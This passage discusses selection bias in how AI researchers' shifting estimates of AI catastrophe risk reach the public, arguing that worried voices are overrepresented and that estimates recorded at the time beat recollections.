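An engineer whose estimate of the risk from AI falls from 10% to 2% has no reason to resign or write an open letter, and few journalists would call her if she did. If 100 people at a lab became more worried and 100 became less worried, but 20 of the first group and only two of the second said so in public, outsiders would hear from ten times as many people who had become more worried as people who had become less worried.

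The people who gather these accounts make the imbalance worse. Palisade Research collected its videos to share researchers' worries with the public, and Zeteo's list contains nine people warning about AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only people who see a serious danger. It opens with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which 48% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The page still opens with that figure even though it includes a remark from 2025, by which time AI Impacts had published a lower figure of 38%.

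Nearly all these people are also prominent, or became so by speaking publicly. A less well-known engineer who started or stopped worrying has probably told only her friends. Most of the accounts also come from memory. Carlini sets out to write what would have convinced him in 2019, which may not be what convinced him later. People who now think the danger is obvious may remember themselves as more naive than they were, or forget a colleague who had been warning them for years.

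Estimates that people gave at the time are more reliable than ones they recall later. Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier, so he was partly relying on memory. Christiano's figures from 2023 are on record, and they show that by September 2026 he had been worried about AI for years. His belief that the danger might be only months away was new, by his account.
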